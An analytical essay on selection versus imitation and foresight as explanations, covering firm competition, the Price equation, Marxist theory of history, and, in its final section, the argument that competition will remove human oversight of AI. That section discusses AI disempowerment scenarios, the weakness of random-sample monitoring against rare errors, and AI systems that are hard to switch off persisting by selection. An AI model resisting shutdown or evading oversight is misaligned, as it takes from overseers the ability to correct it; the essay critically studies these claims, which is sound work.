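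The capitalist class is rarely a unit in this sense, since it keeps no accounts and cannot go bankrupt. A trade union is a better candidate because it has officers and funds and can lose members to a rival. But a theorist who says that unions keep a practice because it attracts members has to know whether the members can leave.

How much one must know about the people inside an organisation depends on the mechanism. If a firm closes whenever it cannot pay its creditors, whatever its managers hoped, the explanation can omit their hopes. But if the managers drop an expensive practice because they expect it to ruin them, the explanation must include that expectation and whether they had the authority to act on it.

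## When competition counts as a selection mechanism

Elster's exception for competition between firms matters because, as Jackson reports, he tied functional explanation entirely to natural selection in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). Jackson points out that this leaves little room for such explanations, since clear cases of natural selection may be hard to find in human societies. Firms are the best candidates, because some go bankrupt while others grow, and their practices may be the reason. Economists have debated how much this explains since 1950, mostly without considering Marx.

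### Alchian's travellers

Economics textbooks around 1950 assumed that a firm chooses whatever will earn it the largest profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. Suppose one plan will earn a firm either nothing or £100,000, and another will earn it between £30,000 and £50,000. The owner may prefer one of them, but neither is "the plan with the largest profit", since either could earn more.

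Alchian proposed looking at firms' results instead of their motives. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether those results come from careful reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller knew where the petrol was. If the petrol moves to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road instead, even though no traveller has changed direction.

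He applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs, and so a better chance of surviving. After some years the average firm uses fewer workers per machine, even though every answer to the survey was true. This process has the causal loop Elster asked for. Using few workers keeps costs down, low costs keep the firm in business, and the firm goes on using few workers.

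Alchian was careful about how much this proves. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not better than some ideal firm, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", he wrote. Survival may also be luck. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and somebody who met only these players might mistake their luck for skill.

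The same mistake is easy to make with old firms. If a thousand firms each have an even chance of surviving any decade, we should expect about one of them to last a century, whatever its practices. To learn anything from its age, we would have to know how many firms started when it did and whether those that shared its practices did better than the others.

### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's question

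Milton Friedman used selection in 1953 to defend the assumption that Alchian had attacked. He argued that firms behave *as if* they knew all their costs and calculated how to earn the highest expected returns, though their real motive could be habit or chance. Firms whose behaviour happened to match the result of that calculation would prosper and could expand, while the others would lose resources and survive only with outside help. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolution and business strategy quotes him as saying that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis".

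The introduction calls Alchian's claim much milder than Friedman's, since Alchian concluded only that selection favours the relatively superior. If three firms make the same product for £10, £9 and £8, competition favours the third, even if an untried method would bring the cost down to £5. Friedman's conclusion requires somebody to have found the £5 method, or something close to it.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation have both cited Alchian's article as support. The defenders of profit maximisation have the weaker claim to it. Alchian acknowledged in a note that a reader might take his argument as a reason why models with perfectly informed firms predict well, but he added that he had already pointed out the dangers of this.

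Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for selection to leave only firms that behave like profit maximisers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, re-examined Winter's answers using later evolutionary theory and noted that Friedman's essay was still often quoted but Winter's critique of it was less well known.

Winter later developed an alternative with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). As Elster describes it in his 2007 book, firms in this theory follow routines, such as setting prices by adding a fixed percentage to costs, rather than trying to maximise anything. They keep these routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, for example because oil prices have risen or a rival has brought out a better product, the firm looks for a new routine. The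 search usually stays close to the old routine, since a firm in trouble can rarely afford large changes.

Firms also have a routine for investment, and put a fixed share of their profits into new production. A firm that finds a better routine by luck therefore grows faster than its rivals, and its routine accounts for a growing share of the industry's output. Elster regards this as the most sophisticated version of the selection argument, but stresses that it does not support Friedman's conclusion, because the theory does not guarantee that any firm will find the best routine, even though better ones spread.

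### Four conditions

Selection can change how common a practice is only if some firms follow it and others don't. If every firm in an industry has a second person check each payment, competition among them cannot reduce checking, however much it costs, until some firm tries doing without it. Alchian said that how common a practice becomes depends on both the chance that someone tries it and its chance of surviving once tried. Selection also removes the variation it depends on. Once the last firm that checks its payments has closed, checking can return only if someone reintroduces it.

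Practices must also persist within firms. Friedman said that profitable behaviour gives a firm the resources to expand, but this makes the behaviour more common only if the firm continues it after expanding. Suppose a shop does well because it happened to stock umbrellas in a wet summer. If it spends the profit on a second shop and stocks both with sun hats, its success has not made stocking umbrellas more common. Routines are important in Nelson and Winter's theory because they last long enough for competition to act on them.

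The third condition is that the practice affects whether firms survive or how fast they grow. Higher profits do not guarantee this, because owners may spend the profits on themselves, and investors or a government may keep a loss-making firm running for years. If firms grow mainly on investors' money, competition will favour whatever attracts investors, which may not be what earns a profit. Elster gives the example of a football club that uses its profits to buy all the best players. It would win so easily that matches would become dull and its income would fall.

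Finally, the environment must change more slowly than selection works. Alchian compared a firm that proceeds by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. If the environment keeps changing, the firm can't even tell whether it is improving, because this year's results aren't comparable with last year's, and it can learn only whether it has survived.

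Elster's main doubt is about this last condition. Everything depends, he says, on how fast competition eliminates inefficient firms compared with how fast their environment changes. He thinks modern firms face such rapid change that those adapting step by step would always be behind. Successful firms are more likely to anticipate change, and large corporations can use political influence to shape their environment. Selection may have been important among the small firms of an earlier, more ruthless capitalism, but Elster says we do not know.

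Elster doesn't measure either speed, and he treats the environment as a single thing. But only the conditions that make a particular practice profitable have to stay stable. Clothing fashions change every season, but a clothing firm that lets customers leave without paying will lose money in any season. One would have to ask, for each practice, how long it has been profitable and how quickly firms without it have shrunk.

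### Copying and foresight

Existing firms can also change what they do. Alchian put great weight on imitation. When people cannot work out which action will pay, they copy what successful firms have in common. He thought that many business conventions, such as standard mark-ups and accepted accounting ratios, had begun this way. Copying could even produce new practices, since a bad copy sometimes works better than the original.

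Imitation can improve a product without any bankruptcies. Elster quotes an example from the Norwegian minister and sociologist Eilert Sundt, who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862 and applied it to boats. Sundt observed that even a very skilled boatbuilder never makes two boats exactly alike. Sailors notice which boat handles better and recommend it as the one to copy. The differences arise by accident, but people choose which to keep, and they can do this without knowing why one boat is better.

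Imitation can form a feedback mechanism, since the good results of a practice in some firms lead others to adopt it. But it can also spread practices that have no good results. Suppose the three most profitable bakeries in a city happen to have blue vans, and other bakers paint their vans blue in the hope of doing as well. Blue vans then spread because those bakeries succeeded, even though the color of their vans didn't contribute to their success.

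Anticipatory choice can happen before anyone has succeeded. A manager might drop a costly check because she expects her rivals to drop theirs and fears losing customers. She may well say afterwards that competition forced her to do it. In one sense she is right, since without rivals she would have had no such fear. But no firm has shrunk or closed, so there has been no selection. She would have dropped the check even if she was wrong about her rivals or about what it cost her.

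| Process | What changes | What people must believe | What records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The size and number of firms with each practice | Nothing in particular | Firms keep their practices while some grow and others shrink or close |
| Imitation | The practices of existing firms | That firms with the practice are doing well | Firms switch after others have prospered |
| Anticipatory choice | The practices of existing firms | That the practice will help or harm them | Firms switch before anyone has gained or lost by it |

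The manager might keep the check if given good evidence that it pays for itself. A firm losing customers to cheaper rivals would instead need a subsidy, or a law requiring all firms to make the check.

The processes can also follow one another. Some firms guess that dropping the check will help them, those that guessed right grow, and other firms then copy them. One can still ask how much of the change each process produced, and can calculate the share due to selection.

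### A hundred firms

Take a hundred firms of equal size that settle insurance claims, with invented figures. In eighty of them a second employee reviews each decision before the firm pays. The review costs money, and these firms grow by 5 per cent a year. The other twenty do without it and grow by 10 per cent. If each firm starts with an output of 1, the industry might look like this a year later:

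| | Output with review | Output without review | Share with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A year later, if no firm changes its practice | 84 | 22 | 79.2% |
| A year later, if 16 firms have also dropped review | 67.2 | 38.8 | 63.4% |

In the second row, only selection operates, and it lowers the share by 0.8 percentage points. In the third row, sixteen of the eighty firms have dropped review during the year. They still grow by only 5 per cent because they have not yet had time to benefit. The share falls by a further 15.8 points, entirely because of those sixteen firms' decisions.

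The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives this division in a general form. Let z be 1 for a firm that reviews its decisions and 0 for one that does not. Let w be the firm's growth factor, which is 1.05 for a firm that grows by 5 per cent. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average growth factor, Δz is the change in a firm's own practice, and E means the average over all firms. (The firms here start out equal. If they did not, each average would have to give larger firms more weight.) The average of z at the start is the share of output with review, 0.80. At the end of the year, when the firms have grown by different amounts, one weights each firm by its new size, which is why w appears in the second term.

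Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and review, which is negative when firms with review grow more slowly. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. The average of w × z is 80 × 1.05 / 100, or 0.84. The average growth factor is 1.06 and the average of z is 0.80, so their product is 0.848. The covariance is therefore −0.008. Dividing it by 1.06 gives −0.0075, which is the 0.8-point fall due to selection.

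For the second term, Δz is −1 in the sixteen firms that dropped review and 0 in the others. The average of w × Δz is −16 × 1.05 / 100, or −0.168. Dividing by 1.06 gives −0.158, which is the 15.8-point fall due to firms' decisions. The two terms add up to a fall of 16.6 points, from 80 to 63.4 per cent.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the growth or the decisions. Firms without review may be growing faster because more of them are in cities where the insurance business is booming. That common cause would make the first term negative even if review cost nothing, as with the railway leases. One could check by comparing firms within the same city. The second term also doesn't show why the sixteen firms dropped review. They may have copied the twenty, acted on a forecast, or obeyed a new owner.

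We can still use arithmetic to rule out selection as the main process. Suppose we know only that the share of output with review fell from 80 to 63.4 per cent in one year, and that firms with review grew by 5 per cent. If selection alone caused the fall, firms without review must have grown by about 142 per cent. If they grew by only about 10 per cent, most of the fall must have come from firms changing their practice.

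Selection is also slow when differences in growth are modest. In the example, the ratio of output with review to output without it falls by about 4.5 per cent a year. For the share of output with review to fall from 99 to 1 per cent, this ratio has to fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. At the example's growth rates, this takes about 198 years (the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of 1.10/1.05). The first fifteen years would reduce the share only from 99 to 98 per cent, because output without review starts from such a small base.

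Little in the insurance business is likely to stay the same for 198 years, so selection this weak would fail the fourth condition. If competition were stronger, so that firms with review shrank by 30 per cent a year while the others grew by 10 per cent, the same change would take about twenty years. But reviewing claims would then be close to ruinous, and most managers would notice long before twenty years had passed.

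### When everyone loses at once

Growth figures from ordinary years can mislead if a practice guards against rare disasters. Suppose a firm without review grows by 10 per cent a year, but in one year out of twenty, on average, it also loses 60 per cent of its size to a large fraud. The effect on the industry depends on whether the frauds strike firms separately or all at once.

If they strike separately and there are many firms, about one in twenty firms without review will suffer each year. The group loses 3 per cent of its output (60 per cent of a twentieth), so its growth factor is 1.10 × 0.97, or 1.067. Growth of 6.7 per cent is still above 5 per cent, so selection still works against review, though it would now take about 570 years to reduce the share from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

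Now suppose that all the firms without review screen claims with the same software, so a fraudster who finds a flaw in it can rob them all. They grow for years and then all lose 60 per cent of their output at once. Over a typical twenty-year period, their output grows by a factor of 1.10^20 × 0.4 = 2.69, or about 5.1 per cent a year. Firms with review grow by a factor of 2.65 over the same period. Doing without review now gives almost no advantage, and if the shared loss were 61 per cent, it would be a disadvantage.

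Each firm faces the same risk in both cases. When losses are separate, however, some firms avoid them for a long time and grow until they produce most of the group's output. When losses are common, a fraud hits every firm at once, so the whole group has to start again from a smaller size. The calculation for separate losses also depends on there being many firms. If three lucky firms grow until they do most of the business, a fraud against one of them is close to a common loss.

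Common losses also make it hard to see which way selection is working. The chance of fifteen years without fraud is about 46 per cent. Over those years, selection alone would reduce the share of output with review from 80 to 66.6 per cent, and anyone who studied the industry would conclude that competition was driving review out. If a fraud came in the sixteenth year, the share would jump to 82.6 per cent, which is higher than at the start.

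That recovery is possible only if some firms still have review. By the fifteenth year, many of their managers would have seen firms without review outgrow theirs for as long as they had been in the business. Given that evidence, copying those firms would be reasonable. If every firm with review did so, the fraud would hit the whole industry, and no firm with review would be left to take over the customers. Imitation can therefore remove a practice that selection would have kept over a longer period.

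### Productivity in American factories

Economists have divided changes in real industries much as the Price equation divides the change among the hundred firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census records of manufacturing plants in the United States to measure how much each plant produced from its labour, capital and materials combined. This measure rose by about 10 per cent in the average industry between 1977 and 1987, and they asked how much of the rise came from plants improving and how much from output shifting between plants.

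| Source of the growth | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that lasted the decade became more productive | 48% | 65% |
| Output shifted towards lasting plants that were already more productive | −8% | 10% |
| Lasting plants that improved also gained output (the cross term) | 34% | (divided between the rows above) |
| New plants replaced less productive ones that closed | 26% | 25% |

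The methods differ in how they weight the plants. The first uses each plant's share of output at the start of the decade, so it needs a separate row for plants that changed in productivity and in size at once. The second uses the average of the shares at the start and the end, which splits that row about equally between the two above it. The Price equation, with its end-of-period weights, would put the whole of it under improvement within plants, making 82 per cent. (It would count the closures as selection, and would need an extra term for plants that had not existed in 1977.)

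The share of growth that came from plants improving is 48, 65 or 82 per cent, depending on the method. The choice of method matters because the cross term could have different causes. A plant may have improved early in the decade and then won customers from its rivals, in which case its growth was due to selection for the improvement. Or the census may have overstated the plant's output in 1987, which would make both its productivity and its share look higher than they were. Foster and colleagues used the second method because it is less sensitive to such errors.

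The contribution of new and closing plants depends on the length of time studied, but hardly on the method. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that would close within a year had about 2 per cent of employment, while those that would close within ten years had 28 per cent. Someone who looked for selection over a single year would find very little. Shifts between plants, including openings and closures, also contributed more during downturns, when less productive plants shrank or closed.

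Some of the conditions for selection seem to hold in manufacturing. According to the same review, plants that are among the most productive in their industry tend to remain so, and unproductive plants are more likely to close, even after allowing for their size and age. This is evidence that something about a plant persists and affects its survival, but it need not be a practice. A plant beside a cheap source of power may also stay productive for decades.

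The figures do not cleanly separate selection from decision, because the census counts plants and a company may own several. If a company's board closes an old factory and builds a better one elsewhere, the change appears as one plant replacing another, even though the company was never near bankruptcy and its directors planned the change. Improvement within plants includes both imitation and foresight, and the figures do not distinguish them.

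In the steel industry, much changed inside the plants that survived. Large mills were losing ground to mini-mills in the 1970s and 1980s, and many plants opened or closed. But Foster and colleagues found that output per hour in the industry rose by about 30 per cent between 1977 and 1987, and that by their first method 93 per cent of this came from improvement within plants that lasted the decade. Many of these plants had cut their workforces drastically. The average steelworker was at a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Competition from mini-mills may well have been the reason, but if so, it worked largely through decisions by the managers of existing mills. We would need the dates of those decisions and the mills' order books to tell whether managers acted because they had already lost orders or because they expected to lose them, and the census collected neither.

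## Whether historical materialism passes the test

The census of American manufacturing covered thousands of plants, but Marx's theory of history is about whole kinds of economy, such as feudalism and capitalism, and there have been only a handful of these. Its defenders often write that the productive forces "select" relations of production, but tools and knowledge cannot choose anything. If a society has certain relations because they would develop its forces, some process must lead from the second fact to the first. Levine and Wright require only that it be plausible that such a process exists, not that anyone understand it in detail.

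Marx's readers have proposed four mechanisms. Only competition between societies closely resembles selection among firms, but for each mechanism we can ask what varies, what persists and what removes the losers.

| Proposed mechanism | What varies | What persists | What removes the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational people reduce their toil | Tools and ways of organising work | Whatever saves effort | People abandon what costs them more effort |
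| Class struggle | The relations each class would set up | The relations the winning class defends | Defeat by another class |
| Competition between societies | Relations of production in different societies | Each society's property and institutions | Conquest, or ruin through trade |
| Choice by states | The relations a state could enforce | The relations its police and soldiers protect | The state stops protecting them |

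### Rational people and scarcity

Cohen's own mechanism depends on his premise that people are rational and face scarcity. In *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory of History*, Chibber (2011) describes it as an intentional mechanism in which each person prefers whatever saves effort, and these preferences together change the relations of production.

Joshua Cohen objected in his 1982 review that rationality and scarcity are not enough to make the productive forces grow. Wright's lecture notes, *Sociology 621. Lecture 6. Critiques & Reconstructions* (2008), explain that people can also become better off through conquest or harsher exploitation. Suppose a lord receives 100 sacks of grain a year. Draining a marsh would bring him 10 more after several years of work, raising his peasants' dues would bring 15 at once, and raiding a neighbour might bring 30. Scarcity gives him a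 reason to want more grain, but not to drain the marsh. Alan Carter points out in *Analytical anarchism* that where some groups live by plunder, producing more can even be dangerous, because it makes a group a more attractive target.

It also matters whose scarcity is meant. Levine and Wright note that medieval Europe at times had nearly as many holy days as working days, and they suspect that most peasants would have preferred life without lords or technical progress to slow progress under lords. But the lords were fighting one another for territory and needed revenue, retainers and weapons, which gave them a reason to take more from the peasants and, indirectly, to improve farming. On this account, the productive forces grew because of feudal relations. Cohen needs the forces to tend to grow independently of the relations, since otherwise they lose the priority he claims for them.

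He and Will Kymlicka later replied that people who have to deal with one another repeatedly may find it rational to cooperate, including in ways that raise production. Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, accepts that this might be so and that he overstated his criticism. But scarcity does not by itself force people into such dealings. The argument also needs some fact about the natural environment that has eliminated societies that would have blocked progress, and that will continue to eliminate them. Joshua Cohen is not convinced that history reveals such a fact.

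Even if people always want better tools, they cannot choose an economic system the way a farmer chooses a plough. Chibber points out that they would have to know of an alternative and be in a position to adopt it. Once they have adopted a system, some of them will profit from it and defend it, even if a more productive one comes along. Van Parijs also saw that there are too few trials, because very few people have had the chance to compare economic systems as farmers have compared many tools.

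### Interests and capacities

Class struggle could remove relations of production that people cannot simply abandon. Levine and Wright object that an interest in new relations does not give a class the capacity to win them. Capacity here means the organisation, ideas and material resources that a class can use in a struggle. They argue that it depends much more on the existing relations of production than on technology.

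They illustrate this with the traditional Marxist account of classical China, without endorsing it. The state was centralised, the towns had no independence, and successful merchants joined the ruling class. The peasants might have gained by removing that class, but they lived in scattered communities and could not act together. So although China's relations of production held back its productive forces, no class could replace those relations, and China stagnated.

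Cohen expected a rising class to attract allies, and he also thought that worsening economic crises would make workers more militant. The traditional Marxist argument that crises must get worse rests on the labour theory of value, which explains a product's value by the labour needed to make it. Cohen rejected that theory, and Levine and Wright say this left him no basis for expecting crises to intensify. Technology does not always strengthen workers either. It brought them together in large factories, but better transport and telecommunications let employers spread production over several countries, and better equipment for police and armies made uprisings harder.

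An organised class may still decide that a revolution would require too much sacrifice. Levine and Wright accept that people join revolutions out of anger or solidarity as well as for gain, which helps to explain why they don't all leave the fighting to others. But Cohen would have to show that outdated relations of production create these feelings, and he did not. Levine and Wright do grant technology some influence, because a technically backward state is more likely to lose a war, and a newly defeated state is less able to put down a revolt.

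The historian Robert Brenner's comparison of three European regions after the Black Death, which Chibber summarises, comes close to a test. French peasants kept their rights to land, while lords east of the Elbe forced peasants into a new serfdom. English lords were too weak to bring back serfdom but strong enough to stop peasants from securing the land, and capitalist farming resulted. Brenner attributes these differences to how strong the lords were in each region. If the regions had similar technology when the plague struck, the level of the productive forces cannot explain why their relations of production diverged. The comparison covers only three regions, which also differed in other ways, but it suggests that the better organised class tends to win class struggles. Nobody has shown that this is usually the class that would do most for production.

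### Competition between societies

In the account that Levine and Wright use, the assault of Western capitalism finally broke the power of China's ruling class. Perhaps, then, the process works between societies rather than within them. Christopher Bertram opened *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (New Left Review, 1990) by observing that the classical accounts presented each transition as coming from inside a society, although Marxists knew that techniques and institutions also spread between societies.

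Alan Carling developed a theory of this kind, which Chibber reconstructs. Medieval Europe contained many political units with different forms of feudalism. Its population collapsed repeatedly, and each collapse weakened the landlords and gave property relations another chance to change. As long as a form like the English one survived somewhere, it would eventually turn into capitalism. The new capitalist society would then outdo its neighbours through trade and investment, or use its greater wealth to defeat them in war.

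This proposal comes closest to meeting the conditions for selection. Societies had different relations of production, kept them for generations and could lose their independence. Chibber's main objection is that war selects for military capacity, which depends only partly on productivity. Suppose an empire has 10 million people and can raise one unit of military supplies from each, while a neighbour has 2 million people and can raise three units from each. The empire raises less per head but more in total, 10 million units to 6 million. Carling himself conceded that a large, backward empire might overcome a smaller and more advanced rival.

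Victory would also have to change how the losers produce. Conquerors can collect tribute and leave production in the villages unchanged, and Chibber doubts that most of them could have imposed new relations of production if they had tried. Rulers might choose to copy a richer neighbour, but they would have to dismantle the arrangements that kept them in power.

These objections are weakest against the spread of capitalism, because it had a greater productivity advantage than any earlier system. But a mechanism that worked for capitalism need not have worked for feudalism or slavery. And if the many countries that became capitalist did so under pressure from the same few powers, they are not independent tests of the mechanism.

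Paul Nolan has argued that Cohen cannot appeal to Darwin in defence of Marx, though others can. Cohen's premises do make the appeal awkward, because he derived the growth of the productive forces from human nature, so each society should tend to develop them even if it has no rivals. An explanation based on competition between societies doesn't require this tendency. Most societies might stagnate while a few come upon better relations of production by accident and displace the rest. A Marxist can accept this Darwinian explanation, but must then give up Cohen's claim that the tendency exists in every society. On an isolated island where the relations of production hold back output, Cohen's theory predicts that those relations should eventually be replaced, whereas competition gives the rulers no reason to change them.

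### States that need revenue

Carter proposes that states choose the relations of production. He complains that Cohen's theory includes economic relations, productive forces and political institutions but leaves out what he calls political forces, meaning soldiers and police, with their weapons and prisons. These forces cost money. People who hold power in a state can keep it only while the state is secure, so they normally have an interest in an economy as productive as their neighbours'. They therefore protect relations of production that will yield enough revenue for defence, and stop protecting those that no longer do.

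Carter's explanation is also functional, but it reverses Marx's order because it explains the economy by what it does for the state. It relies mainly on anticipatory choice, as when a ruler reforms landholding because he fears an invasion. It has an advantage over class struggle as Cohen describes it, because the people who are supposed to make the change already have an army. But Chibber's doubts about copying also apply here. Rulers may depend on the landlords whom a reform would ruin, and reforms often do not turn out as intended.

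A historian could test Carter's theory against Cohen's by looking for cases where the most productive arrangement is hard to tax. Suppose small traders would produce 120 units a year, of which the state could collect 10 per cent, and large estates would produce 100, of which it could collect 20 per cent. On Cohen's theory the traders should prevail because they produce more, while on Carter's the estates should, because the state would collect 20 units from them instead of 12. A historian could also compare states with similar technology, some under threat and others protected by mountains or sea. If the protected states reformed just as early, fear of their neighbours was probably not the reason.

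There have been far more states than modes of production, so such comparisons are possible. But Carter qualifies his claims with "ordinarily", and he allows that a poor country's rulers may rationally help keep its economy underdeveloped. Unless he says beforehand which rulers these are, any underdeveloped economy can be counted as an exception.

### From the best relations to adequate ones

Cohen claimed that new relations of production are the best ones available for developing the productive forces further. Levine and Wright call this the optimality thesis and explain that he needed it because, if several kinds of relations would each let the forces grow, the forces would not explain why a society has one kind rather than another. None of the four mechanisms gives much reason to expect that the relations a society ends up with will be the best available.

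Wright, with Levine and Sober, therefore retreated to a weaker theory. It requires only that relations of production be compatible with the existing forces, meaning at least that they do not make the forces decline. On this theory, a society where both superior and inferior relations are available is more likely to move to the superior ones than to slip backwards. The availability condition is important because it makes the theory consistent with a society stagnating for centuries when no class can bring in anything better.

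In the lecture notes, the weaker claim about growth is that the productive forces are more likely to develop than to regress. Wright gives the example of a society with a 0.1 chance of advancing in any century. If each century's chance is independent of the others, the chance of no advance in 4,000 years is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one advance is about 98.5 per cent.

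With the same figures, the chance of no advance in a thousand years is about 35 per cent, so a millennium of stagnation would hardly count against the theory. A society can also make "some advance" without ending up ahead. If each century also carries a 0.05 chance of losing as much as an advance gains, we should expect four advances and two losses over 4,000 years, and the society has about a one in seven chance of finishing below where it began. Wright can reply that losses are rarer than this, because few people benefit when everyone becomes less productive. But the calculation is the same whether the advances come from lords preparing for war or peasants saving themselves trouble, so it does not show that technology explains the relations of production.

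Evidence that societies regularly adopted relations that made their productive forces collapse would count against the weaker theory. Chibber says that in this version the forces select "against" some relations instead of "for" a particular set. He doubts that Wright's argument shows that new relations will usually promote growth, since a ruling class may prefer a less productive technique if it keeps the producers under control. He thinks the theory is left with only the claim that the forces seldom decline, and he notes that non-Marxist historians of the long run, such as Ernest Gellner and Michael Mann, say the same. Evidence for that claim therefore gives us no reason to prefer Marx's theory to theirs.

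The theory can no longer predict which relations of production will come next. Joshua Cohen gives the example of serfdom replacing slavery in the late Roman Empire. He finds it implausible that serfdom suited the technology of the time better than slavery did, and G. A. Cohen had not claimed that it did. The theory is then compatible with any explanation of the change, including the spread of Christianity. This does not refute the theory, but people hope a theory of history will explain differences like the one between a slave and a serf.

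The theory may also be unable to explain why capitalism arose. In late letters about Russia, Marx said that his argument for the inevitability of capitalism applied only to Western Europe. As Joshua Cohen reconstructs the reasoning, further growth required larger units of production. English peasants each held their own land and tools, so the realistic way to create larger units was to dispossess them and hire them for wages. Russian villages held land in common and might have farmed it on a large scale without capitalism. If this is right, the level of the productive forces explains at most why production had to become larger in scale, and the earlier form of property explains why England became capitalist. The theory gives even less guidance about socialism, since someone could accept all of it and still expect capitalism to last another thousand years.

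### Calvin's sermons

Claims about the superstructure are easier to test because Europe had many towns and preachers but few modes of production. Cohen held that Protestantism arose when it did because it was suited to encouraging enterprise and discipline at work. The sermons that John Calvin, a leader of the Protestant Reformation, preached in Geneva in the mid-sixteenth century could help test this claim.

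Calvin's sermons are good evidence of what he wanted his hearers to believe and do, such as work hard, but they don't show why anyone listened. Even if he preached only out of concern for their salvation, and did not design his doctrine to help business, it might still have spread because it helped business. Reading Calvin alone can therefore test only those of Cohen's four elaborations that concern the preacher's own motives.

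Testing whether usefulness to business made the doctrine spread would require following many preachers. Their sermons varied, printers and pupils preserved some of them, and a preacher who displeased his congregation or the magistrates could lose his post. A historian could sort the sermons from a hundred towns into those that defend profit and those that condemn it. If sermons defending profit won followers in trading towns but not in farming towns, that would support Cohen's claim. If they did equally well in both, their usefulness to business was probably not the reason they succeeded. The historian would also have to allow for a common cause, since trading towns may have had more printers and readers, and any new doctrine would then have spread faster there, even one that condemned profit.

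Finding that Calvin's followers grew rich would not show that Calvinism developed because it helped capitalism. The religion may have developed for unrelated reasons and then happened to help capitalism, which Joshua Cohen lists among the explanations the weakened theory can accept. Finding that the doctrine came before the wealth would not refute G. A. Cohen either, since he explains the religion by what it *would* do for the economy.

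Even the doctrine's success in trading towns could have a simpler explanation than Cohen's: merchants supported preachers who made them feel better about their business. Sermons that excused cheating would help to separate the two explanations, because they would comfort a merchant with a bad conscience but make trade harder for everyone, since nobody could trust a contract. If merchants supported the preachers who gave such sermons as readily as those who demanded honest dealing, the doctrine was probably spreading because it comforted merchants rather than because it helped the economy.

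## The argument that competition will remove human oversight of AI

The argument about AI should in one respect be much easier to test than Marx's theory, because it covers thousands of firms, some of which fail every week, whereas Marx's theory covers a handful of economic systems. But most of what the argument describes has not happened yet.

### How oversight would disappear

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest version. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, presents it as a story that he calls speculative. Companies start by using AI for tasks like writing emails, and people check its work carefully. After months or years in which the checkers find nothing to correct, companies stop paying for checks. They then give the systems larger and vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts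 and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do this lose out to those that don't. His reasoning comes to this:

1. AI systems become good enough to do work that people now do or check.
2. Human oversight of these systems costs time and money.
3. Organisations with less oversight therefore do better than those with more.
4. Organisations that do better grow, while the others shrink, close or copy them.
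5. Human oversight therefore becomes rare.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) likewise expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to firms with less oversight, perhaps so great that they can't compete at all. They also predict "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms have less reason to train staff for tasks that people expect AI to take over. This would also leave fewer people able to oversee the AI.

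In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the argument to armed forces, which they think cannot do without AI if their enemies use it. They stress that nobody has to want to surrender authority. Each decision to rely on AI saves some time or money and looks sensible, but together these decisions leave people with little control.

These accounts do not always distinguish reviewing what a system does from having authority over it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. An insurer that stops reviewing individual claims may still set its system's goals, change the system's rules or switch it off.

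But the authority to stop a system is of little use to managers who never look at its decisions, because they will not know when to use it. They could check a random sample, which would find common mistakes but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets one in 200 wrong. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about five mistakes. But if only one decision that year is disastrous, the sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

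The table separates the steps in these accounts.

| Step | What disappears | Who gains | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops checking because it has found nothing to correct (Hendrycks) | Review of each action | The company, which saves wages | Anticipatory choice, based on its own records |
| Organisations that delegate to AI outgrow the rest (Hendrycks; Kulveit and colleagues) | Review, and later authority | Organisations that delegate | Selection among firms or states |
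| Companies copy more capable designs (Hendrycks) | Any form of control those designs lack | The companies that copy | Imitation |
| Managers and generals rely on AI for fear of falling behind (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Authority | Whoever acts faster, if the fear is justified | Anticipatory choice |
| Firms stop training people for work that AI may take over (Kulveit and colleagues) | Skills that review and authority both need | Firms, which save training costs | Anticipatory choice |
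| Systems that are hard to switch off stay in use (Hendrycks) | Authority | Perhaps nobody, though the design becomes more common | Selection among AI systems |

Only two of the six steps involve selection. The first does not need competition, because a water company with no rivals would also save wages by dropping checks that never find anything.

### What the law would have to say

In Cohen's form, the law behind the argument is that organisations come to do without human oversight whenever doing so would help them outgrow their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist will "eventually" lose their place, but do not say when. If a bank still has people reviewing every loan in 2040, Kulveit and colleagues could say that it will lose its place later.

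In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not used a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. A model would require numbers for the cost of oversight and the growth of firms, and these could turn out to be wrong, although the model would not show that the argument is right. The numbers matter because selection can be very slow. In the earlier example of a hundred insurers, it took about two centuries to make review rare.

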